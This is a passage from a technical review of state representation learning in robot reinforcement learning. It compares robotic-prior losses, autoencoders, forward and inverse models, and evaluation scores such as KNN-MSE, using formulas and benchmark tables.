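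Causality brings in the reward. If the same action earned different rewards in two situations, the situations must differ in something relevant, and their states should be far apart:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{caus}} = \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\lVert s_{t_2} - s_{t_1} \rVert^2} \,\middle|\, a_{t_1} = a_{t_2},\; r_{t_1+1} \neq r_{t_2+1}\right]$$

This fails when the two situations look the same to the robot's sensors, because no encoder of single images can then separate them.

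A fifth assumption, simplicity, is that only a few properties of the world matter. It has no formula. The designer imposes it by giving the state few dimensions.

Jonschkowski relates the priors to Newton's laws of motion, but the connection is loose. A force determines an object's acceleration, not how far it moves in one step, and the third law, about equal and opposite forces, has little to do with rewards. He also offers causal determinism as a more general basis for causality and repeatability, and it justifies them better than Newton's laws do.

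In the arena, causality favors an encoder that stores the target's position. A step east from the same spot can earn a reward of 1 in one run and 0 in another, and only the target's position distinguishes the two situations. Repeatability extends the distinction to places where the reward is always zero. On the ring of 30 cells with a reward in cell 12, staying put earns a reward in cell 12 but not in cell 9, so causality pushes the states of these two cells apart. If cells 10 and 13 shared a state, a step left from it would lead to two distant states, those of cells 9 and 12, and the repeatability loss would rise. The loss therefore favors separating cells 10 and 13, while predicting the current reward alone would not.

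### Pulling states together and pushing them apart

A constant encoder, which maps every observation to the same state, has zero loss under slowness, proportionality and repeatability. Only the causality loss penalizes this collapse. Identical states have a similarity of 1, so a constant encoder has a causality loss of 1, and the loss falls as the states move apart.

A simple example shows where these forces balance. An encoder places a row of cells at equal distances $c$ along a line, and the robot moves one cell at a time. The only pairs that earn different rewards for the same action are two cells apart. Every step changes the state by the same amount, so proportionality and repeatability add nothing, and with equal weights the total is

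$$\mathcal{L}(c) = c^2 + e^{-(2c)^2} = c^2 + e^{-4c^2}$$

The loss is 1 at $c = 0$. Its derivative is zero when $e^{-4c^2} = 1/4$, which gives $c \approx 0.59$ and a loss of about 0.60.

This calculation doesn't use the real size of the cells, so cells 10 centimetres wide and cells a metre wide end up the same distance apart in the learned state. That distance does depend on the weights and on the position of the rewards. Multiplying the causality term by 4 increases $c$ to 0.83, and with a weight of 1/4 or less the constant encoder becomes the best solution. If the pairs with different rewards were ten cells apart instead of two, $c$ would be 0.21. A person therefore can't read distances in the learned state as metres, or compare them between encoders trained with different weights or on different tasks.

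The same balance determines which distractors enter the state. Suppose the encoder adds a number for the flickering screen, -0.5 for black and 0.5 for white. This number jumps by 1 on half of the steps, which adds 0.5 to the slowness loss. It also moves half of the compared pairs further apart, but this only lowers the causality loss from 0.25 to 0.17. The total loss is therefore lower when the encoder leaves the screen out, even if it would store the number on a smaller scale.

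Now suppose the screen is replaced by a lamp that is on throughout some runs and off throughout the others. The lamp never changes during a run, so encoding whether it is on doesn't increase the slowness loss. Doing so still lowers the causality loss, because it moves apart pairs of images from different runs. An encoder that includes the lamp therefore has a lower total loss, even though the lamp is irrelevant to the task. Slowly moving distractors fall between these two cases.

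Jonschkowski set the weights to 1 for slowness and causality and to 5 for proportionality and repeatability, so that their gradients had similar magnitudes. He put little effort into tuning them and reports that equal weights also worked well in all his experiments. This suggests performance is robust to the weights, but the scale of the state still depends on them.

### Slot cars and a mobile robot

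In the simulated slot-car task, the robot sets the speed of a red car while a green car drives at random speeds. The reward increases with the red car's speed, but the robot gets -10 if the car takes a sharp turn too fast and leaves the track. The robot sees the scene from above as a 16-by-16-pixel colour image. Jonschkowski trained a linear encoder on 5,000 random steps.

When the state had two numbers, the encoded images formed a circle. Each point's position on the circle corresponded to the red car's position on the track, and the state did not encode the green car. When the state had five numbers, the states varied in four directions. The two strongest corresponded to the red car and the other two to the green car.

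His explanation is that the car's speed is noisy, so the same action at nearly the same place sometimes keeps the car on the track and sometimes doesn't. Causality requires the states in these two cases to differ, and the green car's position can distinguish them. By the designer's own measure, the five-number state, which included the distractor, was at least as good as the two-number state. Its final loss on validation data was slightly lower (0.45 against 0.49), although the two runs also used different amounts of regularization. A constant encoder would have had a loss of 1.

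The other task was to drive a robot to one corner of a square room with coloured walls. The two-number states formed a square that matched the robot's position, whether the camera was on the robot or above the room. Adding seven moving shapes to the floor and walls left the loss at 0.36. Even with five numbers available, the states stayed close to a plane, so the encoder used only two directions.

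Jonschkowski chose the shapes' colours to match the background in the green and blue channels, so a linear encoder could easily remove the shapes by ignoring the red channel.

In a harder version, the robot could turn as well as drive. With a learned state of five numbers, it collected an average reward of about 430 per 50-step episode and needed about one step more to reach the corner than a robot that knew its true position and heading. The same reinforcement learning method failed on the raw images, and the robot usually rotated on the spot or didn't move. Encoders reused unchanged for three other tasks in the same room worked about as well as encoders trained for each task.

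Jonschkowski repeated the experiment with a real robot carrying four webcams in a room 3.2 metres wide, while a person walked around as a distractor. After 2,000 steps, or about 50 minutes, the robot had learned to drive to the corner, and he tested it from five starting positions. The encoder never received the robot's position directly, but the reward depended on that position, which a laser scanner measured, so the causality loss gave the encoder some information about it.

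### When a distractor stands still

Lesort, Seurin and colleagues (2017) tested the four losses on harder images in *Unsupervised state representation learning with robotic priors*, basing the encoder on ResNet18, a large image-recognition network. In their main task, a simulated Baxter robot reached for a button on a table, and the learned three-number state was supposed to capture the position of the robot's left hand.

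They also added a fifth loss. Whenever the robot reaches a chosen reference point, its state should be the same:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert s_{t_2} - s_{t_1} \rVert^2 \,\middle|\, \text{the robot is at the reference point at both times}\right]$$

The scores below are KNN-MSE, which measures how far apart the true positions are for images that are neighbours in the learned state. Lower is better, but scores are only comparable within a row. The first column of scores uses the true position as the state, which gives a reference value for each dataset.

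| Dataset | True position | Supervised encoder | Four priors | Five priors | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile robot in a room | 0.172 | 0.185 | 0.253 | 0.217 | 1.7 |
| Robot arm, small moving distractors | 0.024 | 0.030 | 0.079 | 0.053 | 0.099 |
| Robot arm, second arm fixed during each run | 0.035 | 0.071 | 0.280 | 0.078 | 0.148 |
| Robot arm, colours change between runs | 0.022 | 0.040 | not reported | 0.196 | 0.267 |

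The third dataset is the important one for interpretation. The robot's right arm did nothing, but it was in a different position in each of the 26 runs. With the four original priors, the learned state formed a separate cluster for each run and scored worse than the autoencoder. Lesort and colleagues point out that none of the four losses brings states from different runs together. The lamp example suggests that the causality loss even rewards keeping them apart.

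The reference point almost completely fixed the problem with this dataset. It worked less well when the table and every object changed colour between runs, and worse still (0.230) when the reference point was the hand's starting position instead of the button. It also requires someone to mark when the robot is at the reference point, which gives the encoder a small part of the true state.

This remedy would do harm in the arena, where the target, like the idle arm, stays still during a run and moves between runs. Forcing the state to be the same whenever the robot stands at a certain spot would pull together states that should differ because the target has moved. The designer has to know that the differences between runs don't matter before training the encoder to ignore them.

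The benchmark also shows that inspecting states by eye can be misleading. On the dataset with changing colours, some retrieved neighbours looked convincingly similar to the original image, with the hand in much the same place. Yet a plot of all the states was disordered, with rewarded and unrewarded positions mixed together.

Jonschkowski's thesis describes an extension for cases where differences between runs do matter. The robot controls one slot car in some runs and another in others, and a second network $\chi$ assigns each image a probability for each task. The extra loss assumes that the task never changes during a run:

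$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} = \mathbb{E}\left[H(\chi_{t_1}, \chi_{t_2}) \,\middle|\, \text{same run}\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-H(\chi_{t_1}, \chi_{t_2})} \,\middle|\, \text{different runs}\right]$$

Here $H$ is the cross-entropy, which is large when the two assignments disagree. The second term assumes that two runs have different tasks, which is often false. Alone, this term made the network divide two tasks among all five available categories, and the resulting states were poor. The first term alone worked about as well as both together.

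### Using the reward or the size of the action

Jonschkowski's formulas compare moments when the robot took exactly the same action, but with continuous controls, two actions are almost never identical. Two later studies of robot navigation replaced this condition in different ways.

Botteghi, Obbink and colleagues (2020), in *Low Dimensional State Representation Learning with Reward-shaped Priors*, compare moments at which the reward changed by a similar amount. Their versions of proportionality, causality and repeatability are

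$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\lVert \Delta s_{t_2} \rVert - \lVert \Delta s_{t_1} \rVert\right)^2 \,\middle|\, \Delta r_{t_1} \approx \Delta r_{t_2}\right], \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\lVert s_{t_2} - s_{t_1} \rVert^2} \,\middle|\, r_{t_1} \neq r_{t_2}\right],$$

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\lVert s_{t_2} - s_{t_1} \rVert^2}\, \lVert \Delta s_{t_2} - \Delta s_{t_1} \rVert^2 \,\middle|\, \Delta r_{t_1} \approx \Delta r_{t_2}\right]$$

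Each of these has a weight of 15, compared with 3 for slowness. The assumption that similar changes in reward mean similar changes in state is false whenever unrelated events earn the agent the same reward. For example, a step towards the target from the east earns the same reward as one from the west.

The losses were tested on a simulated TurtleBot with a camera and a laser scanner. With these losses, the robot crashed less often during training than with the original priors, and it learned almost as fast as a robot that knew its true pose. A policy trained on the raw observations did not converge within 1,200 episodes.

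The choice of reward also changed the learned state. When the reward depended on distance to the target, states at similar distances formed clusters, while states with similar orientations were more spread out. When the reward depended on orientation, the states clustered by both orientation and distance. A plot of the learned states therefore partly reflects the reward function.

Botteghi and colleagues also found that four of the state's ten dimensions were needed to describe its variation in four environments, and five in the one with an obstacle on the robot's path. They compared the components with four physical properties: the robot's two coordinates, its orientation and its distance from the target. The match was only partial, even though there were four components and four properties. The first component had a correlation of 0.86 with one coordinate, but the second correlated with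 the other coordinate (0.68), the orientation (0.70) and the distance (0.80). The fourth had no correlation above 0.19 with any of them.

They then moved the encoder and policy to a real robot without further training and recorded ten trajectories to the target. When they switched off the lights, the robot turned on the spot without hitting anything, and it drove to the target once the lights came back on.

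The following year, Botteghi, Alaa and colleagues (2021), in *Low Dimensional State Representation Learning with Robotics Priors in Continuous Action Spaces*, used the action as a weight instead of a condition. For slowness, a large action excuses a large change:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{slow}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\lVert \Delta s_t \rVert\, e^{-\alpha \lVert a_t \rVert}\right)^2\right]$$

Proportionality and repeatability keep their original form, but each pair counts in proportion to $e^{-\beta \lVert a_{t_1} - a_{t_2} \rVert^2}$, which is 1 for equal actions. Causality becomes

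$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{caus}} = \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\lVert s_{t_2} - s_{t_1} \rVert^2}\, e^{-\beta \lVert a_{t_1} - a_{t_2} \rVert^2}\right]$$

The name no longer fits this formula, because the formula no longer includes the reward. It pushes apart all pairs with similar actions, whether or not their rewards differed. This prevents collapse but gives the encoder no information about what matters to the task. The policy received the target's coordinates separately, so the learned state didn't need to contain them.

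The causality loss had a weight of 2, and the other losses had a weight of 1. A five-number state learned in 20 epochs led to a higher success rate in three simulated environments than earlier sets of priors or a 20-number autoencoder state learned in 200 epochs. Botteghi and colleagues show the success rates only as curves. They report that the system worked on a real robot despite changes in lighting and a moving obstacle.

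### Positions, velocities and control

The earlier sets of priors leave the dimensions of the state without any assigned role. Jonschkowski, Hafner and colleagues (2017), in *PVEs*, divided the state into positions and velocities. The encoder produces only the positions, $p_t = \phi(o_t)$, and a fixed formula computes the velocities from them, $v_t = \alpha(p_t - p_{t-1})$. This relation is built into the architecture, so training cannot break it. They kept slowness for the positions and added these losses:

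| Prior | Assumption | Loss | A case where it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | Positions of relevant things vary | $\mathbb{E}[e^{-\lVert p_a - p_b \rVert}]$ for random pairs | A door that matters but stayed shut during data collection |
| Inertia | Velocities change slowly | $\mathbb{E}[\lVert v_t - v_{t-1} \rVert^2]$ | A ball bouncing off a wall |
| Conservation | Speeds change slowly | $\mathbb{E}[(\lVert v_t \rVert - \lVert v_{t-1} \rVert)^2]$ | A robot braking hard |
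| Controllability | Things the robot controls are relevant | $e^{-\mathrm{Cov}(a_{t,i},\, v_{t+1,i} - v_{t,i})}$ | A switch for a lamp that has no bearing on the task |

Like the causality prior, the variation prior keeps the states spread out, but it does not use rewards. It also does not specify which variations are relevant. The slowness prior then favours those that change gradually.

The encoder was tested on three simulated tasks, using five numbers to represent position. For a pendulum, the learned positions formed a circle in a plane. For a pole on a cart, they formed a tube, with the cart's position varying along its length and the pole's angle varying around its circumference. Reinforcement learning on these states reached optimal performance on the pendulum task, and also on the cart task when the camera moved with the cart. Neither task was learned with a random, untrained encoder.

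The third task, catching a ball in a cup on a string, violated several assumptions. The robot could jerk the cup from one end of its range to the other in a few time steps. Jonschkowski and colleagues cut the weight of the squared inertia loss from 0.1 to 0.001 and that of the conservation loss from 0.2 to 0.005, and added a controllability loss with a weight of 0.5. These changes improved the state, but a network trained to predict the cup's horizontal velocity from it still had a squared error of 0.67, compared with 0.0003 for the pendulum's angular velocity. The true values were normalized, so always guessing the average would probably not do much worse. The robot did better with this state than with a random encoder but couldn't solve the task consistently.

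The controllability loss links action dimension $i$ to state dimension $i$, so a person knows in advance where to look for its effect. Thomas and colleagues (2017), in *Independently Controllable Factors*, use a less direct link called selectivity. Each dimension $k$ has its own small policy, and training rewards the pair when the policy's actions change that dimension and little else:

$$\mathrm{sel}_k = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\lvert s_{t+1,k} - s_{t,k} \rvert}{\sum_j \lvert s_{t+1,j} - s_{t,j} \rvert}\right]$$

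Selectivity is 1 if only dimension $k$ changes. In the arena, moving east and west could control one dimension and moving north and south another. The assumption that the agent can change one factor at a time is false for a robot that pushes a box, because the robot and the box move together. Storing the target also doesn't increase selectivity.

François-Lavet and colleagues (2019), in *Combined Reinforcement Learning via Abstract Representations*, let the designer choose the direction outright. Their transition model predicts the change $\tau(s, a)$ that an action causes in the learned state. An optional interpretability loss compares the first $n$ numbers of this change with a direction $v(a)$ that the designer has assigned to the action:

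$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{interp}} = -\cos\left(\tau(s, a)_{1:n},\, v(a)\right)$$

If the designer sets $v(\text{east}) = (1, 0)$, the loss is lowest when a step east increases the first number and leaves the second unchanged. The cosine ignores length, so this loss assigns east to an axis but doesn't set the axis's scale. It also assumes that an action has the same direction everywhere. That suits a robot that moves north, south, east and west, but not one that drives forward, because the effect of driving forward depends on which way the robot is facing.

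The newer anti-collapse penalties also contain such assumptions, but about the overall distribution of states rather than physics. The variance term in *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) serves the same purpose as the variation prior. Pushing the states towards a Gaussian also assumes a shape for the distribution, so *No Gaussian Required* (2026) is in effect objecting to a false prior. For example, a pendulum's positions form a circle, which has no points in the middle, where a Gaussian is densest.

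### Is a good fit evidence for the assumptions?

A smooth path in a plot of the learned states from one run is weak evidence that the world changes smoothly. The slowness loss penalizes every jump, and the encoder can reduce it by leaving out whatever jumps. For example, a car's learned state would look smoother if it left out the traffic light, which changes abruptly. Similarly, Botteghi and colleagues present the smoothness of their state plots as a sign of quality, but their losses train the encoder to produce smooth states. The higher success rates are better evidence because they depend on whether the robot reaches the target.

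Properties of the learned states are stronger evidence of structure in the world when the losses do not require them. No formula in the slot-car experiment includes a circle, so the circular arrangement of the states must come from the track. The losses also did not require the navigation states to stay near a plane when five dimensions were available, or the states learned from two different cameras to form matching squares, so these properties must come from the environment too.

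A poor fit can reveal a false assumption, but the training loss may not show it. The 26 clusters in the benchmark are consistent with all four priors, but Lesort and colleagues could recognize them as a failure because they had the hand's true positions. For the ball and cup, the researchers identified the false assumptions from their knowledge of the task, and the true velocities showed how much information was missing.

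A designer can test an assumption by leaving its loss out of training and measuring that loss afterwards on new data. If a state trained without the proportionality loss still changes by equal amounts for equal actions on the open floor, and doesn't change when a wall blocks the robot, the regularity comes from the environment. If the designer has tied the state's first number to the action of moving east, they can test what it represents by carrying the robot east. The robot has taken no action, so if the number still rises, the encoder is tracking the robot's position.

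## How do the four families compare on the same tasks, and what happens when they are combined?

The experiments so far used different robots, images and rewards, so they can't show which family of losses does best. A fair comparison trains every encoder on the same images and scores the learned states with the same method. The result depends heavily on which scoring method is used. In one comparison, the learned state that best preserved positions led to a policy that earned almost no reward.

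### Scoring a learned state

The most direct way to score a learned state is to measure the reward a policy earns when it acts on that state. Echchahed and Castro point out that this takes a lot of time and data, because rewards vary from run to run and with the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm. A high reward also doesn't show that a person can read the state. The policy is a neural network, so it can learn to separate the robot's position from the target's even when each number in the state mixes the two. Policies can also earn high rewards when trained directly on images, where a single colour input of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers.

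KNN-MSE compares the learned state with the true one. For each image, it finds the $k$ nearest neighbours in the learned state and measures how far apart they are in the true state. Raffin, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *S-RL Toolbox*, write it as

$$\text{KNN-MSE}(s) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{s' \in \text{KNN}(s,k)} \lVert \tilde{s} - \tilde{s}' \rVert^2$$

where $\tilde{s}$ is the true state that belongs to the learned state $s$. The score for an encoder is the average over all images.

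Suppose three images show a robot at 0, 1 and 5 metres along a corridor, and $k = 1$. One encoder outputs 0, 10 and 50. The first two images are each other's nearest neighbours, and the third image's nearest neighbour is the second. The squared true distances are 1, 1 and 16, so the score, which is their mean, is 6. Another encoder outputs 0, 30 and 10. Now the first and third images are each other's nearest neighbours, and the second image's nearest neighbour is the third. The squared true distances are 25, 16 and 25, so the score rises to 22. The true positions would also score 6, because the third image has no close neighbour. Comparisons therefore usually list the true state's score as a reference.

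KNN-MSE only checks small neighbourhoods, so cutting an encoder's map of the room in half and swapping the halves could leave the score almost unchanged. The score also depends on the scale of each dimension, so a dimension that tracks a distractor can determine the neighbours if its range is large enough. An image's neighbours also often come from the same run, a moment earlier or later. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) avoids the last two problems by standardizing each dimension and excluding images from the same run. In its examples from a cube-lifting task, the neighbours found by DreamerV3, which reconstructs images, shared a background, while those found by the study's own bisimulation method shared a task state.

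A third score uses correlation. For each true variable $\tilde{s}_i$, Raffin and colleagues look for the learned dimension that follows it most closely:

$$\text{GTC}_i = \max_j \left| \rho(\tilde{s}_i, s_j) \right|$$

GTC stands for ground truth correlation, and $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation coefficient. A value of 1 means that one learned dimension rises or falls linearly with the true variable. Rotating a perfect map of the room by 45 degrees would lower both coordinates' scores from 1 to 0.71, although the map would still represent every position. The score can also be high for a state that consists mostly of distractors, because it counts only the best-matching dimension.

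A regression score avoids the problem with rotation, because a probe can combine several learned numbers to predict a true variable, but the result depends on the type of probe. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) compares a new world model with its predecessor, LeWorldModel, on a block-pushing task. The older model's state predicted the block's angle better when the probes were linear, but the new model's state predicted every tested variable better when the probes were small neural networks.

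Probes also need controls. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) trains a control probe on shuffled labels and reports every other error as a percentage of the control's. *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (2026) checks whether the variables can be recovered from the observations. It recovered them with an $R^2$ of about 0.85, so if the learned state lacked them, the cause was not a lack of information in the observations.

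A good probe score doesn't guarantee good behaviour. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports that its model matched or beat a rival on every probe of an agent's position in two rooms, yet planned worse. In *No Gaussian Required*, two variants planned reasonably well even though linear probes predicted a block's orientation poorly from their states. Another variant, whose states gave better predictions, planned worse. Echchahed and Castro describe two probes that don't need the true state, one predicting the reward and the other an expert's action. Scores on these probes correlated strongly with performance on the control tasks.

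### The S-RL Toolbox comparison

The Toolbox comparison covers all four families. In one task, a small car drives forward, backward, left or right, and gets a reward of 1 at the target and -1 at a wall. In another, a robot arm has to push a button. The target or button either stays in one place or moves between runs, which makes four datasets. A fifth comes from a real arm with distracting objects nearby. Each encoder trained on 10,000 images collected with random actions. The table shows KNN-MSE, where lower is better.

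| Encoder | Car, fixed target | Car, moving target | Arm, fixed button | Arm, moving button | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True state | 0.0099 | 0.0164 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0105 |
| Autoencoder | 0.0168 | 0.7213 | 0.0034 | 0.0027 | 0.0179 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.0161 | 0.1295 | 0.0032 | 0.0027 | 0.0177 |
| Forward model | 0.5111 | 1.1557 | 0.1425 | 0.2564 | 0.0796 |
| Inverse model | 0.0191 | 0.7703 | 0.0182 | 0.2705 | 0.0521 |
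| Forward and inverse | 0.0164 | 0.7467 | 0.0176 | 0.2705 | 0.0368 |
| Robotic priors | 0.0200 | 0.0900 | 0.0029 | 0.0027 | 0.0213 |

The forward model alone has the worst score on four of the five datasets. Collapse would explain this. Adding an inverse model lowers the score for the car with a fixed target from 0.51 to 0.016.

When the target moves, the true state in this table is the robot's position relative to the target. An inverse encoder can store the robot's own position perfectly and still score badly, because the target may be in different places in two images that show the robot in the same place. The table gives one score per method and no spread over repeated training runs, so a gap like the one between the two autoencoders on the second dataset may be partly due to chance.

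Of the learned states, the one from the robotic priors has the lowest KNN-MSE for the car with a moving target. Yet a policy trained on that state for two million steps earned a reward of only 5.4 per episode, compared with 138.5 for the autoencoder and 229.7 for the true state. The priors produce a separate cluster of states for each run, as they did for the robot with the idle arm. An image's neighbours therefore come from its own run, in which the target never moved, and this probably explains the low KNN-MSE. The policy fails because a new run produces states unlike those it was trained on.

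Raffin and colleagues conclude that the average correlation is a good indicator of reward. Ranking the five states they compare by correlation gives the same order as ranking them by reward, but the average correlation is 0.37 for the priors and 0.38 for the autoencoder, a difference far too small to predict the gap of 133 between their rewards.

### One state in two parts

*Decoupling Feature Extraction from Policy Learning* (Raffin, Hill and colleagues, 2019) studies combinations of losses on the same kinds of task. The usual method is to add the losses up and apply the total to the whole state. However, the losses can oppose each other, according to SRL Zoo's *Learning a State Representation*, the documentation for the Toolbox's training code. In the arena, for example, a reconstruction loss favours storing the flickering screen, while a forward loss favours leaving it out.

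Their alternative was to divide a state of 200 numbers into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{split}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{AE}}(s_{1:198}) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}}(s_{1:198}) + 2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}(s_{199:200})$$

The first 198 numbers serve reconstruction and reward prediction, and the last two serve the inverse model. For the arm, the inverse model has ten numbers instead of two. Both parts come from the same encoder.

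The reward loss trains a small network to predict, from two consecutive states, whether the step earned a reward. Predicting the reward requires the states to contain information about the target, which the inverse loss does not require. A representation trained only to predict reward can fail to distinguish places that earn no reward, as on the ring of 30 cells.

The experiment used four simulated tasks, each with a target that moved between runs. Each encoder trained on 20,000 images collected while taking random actions, and then PPO trained the policy, with ten runs per method. The table shows the average reward per episode at the end of training, with standard errors. The upper limit is 250 for the three driving tasks and 5 for the arm.

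| Input to the policy | Car, target is a line | Car, target is a point | Arm | Three-wheeled robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True state | 211.6 ± 14.0 | 234.4 ± 1.3 | 4.2 ± 0.5 | 243.7 ± 1.2 |
| State from an encoder trained on true positions | 189.7 ± 14.8 | 213.5 ± 6.0 | 3.1 ± 0.3 | 243.9 ± 1.8 |
| Raw pixels | 215.7 ± 9.6 | 231.5 ± 3.1 | 2.6 ± 0.3 | 185.2 ± 7.8 |
| Features from an untrained network | 211.9 ± 10.0 | 208.0 ± 6.1 | 4.1 ± 0.3 | 201.5 ± 5.7 |
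| Autoencoder | 188.8 ± 13.5 | 192.6 ± 8.9 | 3.4 ± 0.3 | 230.3 ± 3.2 |
| Losses combined on one state | 216.3 ± 10.0 | 183.6 ± 9.6 | 2.9 ± 0.3 | 216.8 ± 5.6 |
| Split state | 205.1 ± 11.7 | 232.1 ± 2.2 | 3.7 ± 0.3 | 237.8 ± 2.1 |

The split state was the most consistent of the learned states, but on the arm task an untrained network with random weights did slightly better and nearly matched the true state. Raffin and colleagues suggest that random features work when the images are simple enough for the features to keep the useful information. Random features are an important baseline because a learned state that beats raw pixels doesn't show that its training objective helped if an untrained network beats raw pixels too.

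The split state mainly helped policies learn faster. When the car had a point as its target, the policy using the split state earned a reward of 205.5 after one million steps, compared with 136.3 for the policy using raw pixels. After five million steps the two were level. When Raffin and colleagues transferred policies for the three-wheeled robot from simulation to the real machine, those based on the split state, the autoencoder or the true positions behaved more steadily than the rest.

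Reward was also a poor guide to readability for the three-wheeled robot. The policy using the autoencoder's state got a reward of 230.3, although the state's best correlations were only about 0.5 with the robot's coordinates and 0.2 with the target's. Using latent traversals, Raffin and colleagues found that changing a single dimension could move both the robot and the target in the reconstructed image. Combining the losses raised the correlations for the robot to about 0.95, but the policy's reward was lower, at 216.8. With the split state, the correlations were 0.98 for both of the robot's coordinates, and 0.61 and 0.73 for the target's.

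Because the state is split, someone looking for the robot can plot the last two numbers and ignore the other 198. The inverse model is linear, so they can also expect each action to shift the plotted point in its own direction. The target has no numbers of its own, and its position is spread somewhere among the 198 that also have to describe the rest of the image, which in the arena would include the flickering screen. The correlation score takes the best match from all 200 numbers, so confirming that the robot's position is in the last two would require recomputing the score for each part.

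### Adding and removing losses

Raffin and colleagues also trained variants with different sets of losses on the task where the car's target is a point. The table shows rewards after two million training steps. The figure for the split state comes from their comparison of training lengths, because their table of variants repeats the five-million-step result.

| Losses | Correlation, robot x and y | Correlation, target x and y | Reward |
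|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.52, 0.51 | 0.24, 0.23 | 138.5 |
| Reward prediction | 0.57, 0.43 | 0.32, 0.57 | 150.1 |
| Reconstruction; inverse model in its own part | 0.94, 0.94 | 0.37, 0.40 | 185.4 |
| Reconstruction and reward prediction together | 0.41, 0.37 | 0.70, 0.46 | 200.7 |
| Reward prediction; inverse model in its own part | 0.85, 0.92 | 0.48, 0.67 | 211.0 |
| Split state | 0.81, 0.84 | 0.64, 0.39 | 219.5 |
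| Split state with a forward loss added to the inverse part | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.31, 0.33 | 159.6 |

The inverse model mainly improves the learned state's correlation with the robot's position, and reward prediction mainly improves its correlation with the target's position. Combining the two gave almost as much reward without reconstruction (211.0) as with it (219.5), and the difference is within the standard errors. Reconstruction still produces images that a person can inspect.

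Adding a forward loss brought the robot's correlations close to 1, but it roughly halved one of the target's correlations and lowered the reward by 60 points. The forward loss acted only on the two numbers for the robot, so it must have affected the target through the encoder that both parts share. The relative weights of the losses matter for the same reason. When reconstruction had ten times the weight of the other losses, the reward fell to 176.5, and Raffin and colleagues say the model behaved like an autoencoder.

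A forward loss can also help. Zhang, Satija and Pineau (2018), in *Decoupling Dynamics and Reward for Transfer Learning*, trained an encoder with a decoder, a forward model and an inverse model, froze the encoder, and trained a policy on its output. For a simulated four-legged robot, the average reward over five runs was 508 with the full model. It fell to 281 without the forward model, 80.5 without the inverse model and 37.5 with neither. The four versions ranked in the same order on a simulated swimmer. In a maze, the full model earned 8.14 and the version without a forward model earned 6.04, while the two versions without an inverse model both earned about -0.86.

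Their decoder also had to rebuild the next observation from the predicted state, so the forward model could not succeed by discarding information. This may be why the forward model helped there but hurt in the split state. For the two walking and swimming robots, the encoder received joint readings rather than images and turned them into 200 numbers, so the autoencoder's low reward in those tasks has little to do with losing small objects from an image. It suggests that a policy can struggle with a badly arranged state even when the information is available.

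An inverse loss kept the poking robot's features from shrinking to zero, and *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) shows that it also penalizes partial losses of information. Suppose two actions, $a_1$ and $a_2$, lead from the same situation to different outcomes, and the encoder gives both outcomes the same learned state. The forward model can then predict that state perfectly. The inverse model can't tell which action the agent took, so its best guess is their average. If the agent takes $a_1$ with probability $p$, the expected squared error is at least

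$$p(1-p)\,\lVert a_1 - a_2 \rVert^2$$

which is above zero whenever the actions differ and both occur. Training can lower the inverse loss only by separating the two outcomes.

*Sensorimotor World Models* used this pair of losses to train encoders with 64-number states on images of coloured dots. The states varied mainly in four directions when two dots were controlled independently, and in two directions when the dots moved together. When a second dot moved at random, outside the agent's control, the encoder left it out. The limitation is that these losses also would not train the encoder to include a target that the agent can't control.

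*Robust Robotic Control from Pixels using Contrastive Recurrent State-Space Models* (2021) found that adding either an inverse loss or reward prediction to a forward model greatly improved performance on every task except reacher, in which an arm has to reach a target. On reacher, reward prediction mattered much more than the inverse loss.

### What researchers use now

Many of the methods that Echchahed and Castro review combine objectives. Some researchers add an inverse model to a bisimulation method to keep the state from collapsing when rewards are rare, and others add one to contrastive learning. Echchahed and Castro recommend auxiliary tasks such as reconstruction and reward prediction for environments with few rewards, although they note that reward prediction works best when rewards are not too rare. They also warn that an auxiliary task is not guaranteed to help the main one. None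 of their six classes corresponds to the robotic priors, but contrastive methods that treat neighbouring time steps as similar share the priors' assumption of gradual change.

Recent comparisons support that warning. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *PvP*, trained a humanoid robot with 31 joints using PPO alone and with each of four added representation losses. On a task of imitating human movements, adding a variational autoencoder made performance worse than PPO alone. Their own contrastive method, which had access to simulator information during training, did best. They also found that applying a representation loss at every update could slow learning, so they applied it only at intervals. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* reports that a forward loss applied directly to a shared state may constrain that state too much, much as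 in Raffin and colleagues' last variant.

Even when a model produces pictures, their quality may not reveal which loss trained it. In *What Makes Video World Model Latents Action-Relevant* (2026), changing the added loss raised the $R^2$ for predicting actions from 0.52 to 0.63, while a standard measure of image quality stayed at about 18.8.

### What each family tends to keep

The table applies these results and the earlier calculations to the arena, which has a small target and a large flickering screen. Each loss is used alone. Reward prediction has its own row because designers often add it to the other losses.

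| Loss | Robot | Target | Flickering screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | Usually kept, but often mixed with other factors | Often lost, because it covers few pixels | Kept, because it covers many |
| Forward model | May be lost through collapse | May be kept, since it is easy to predict, but the loss doesn't require it | Dropped, unless its changes are predictable |
| Inverse model | Kept, at least as far as needed to identify the action | No incentive to keep it | No incentive to keep it, though traces may remain |
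| Robotic priors | Often kept within a run, but not always comparable between runs | Favoured by the causality loss, but may appear only as separate clusters for each run | Dropped, though a lamp that changes only between runs may be kept |
| Reward prediction | Kept as far as needed to predict the reward | Kept as far as needed to predict the reward | No incentive to keep it |

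## Why do the dimensions of a learned state not come with meanings?

An encoder can record the robot's position perfectly and still spread it over every number in the learned state. None of the four families of loss prevents this in general, because almost every solution has alternatives with exactly the same loss whose numbers mean something different. Assumptions about time, actions or sparse effects can exclude many of these alternatives, and several theorems from 2026 establish how much each assumption narrows the set of solutions. Even under the strongest assumptions, a person has to find out what each number represents.

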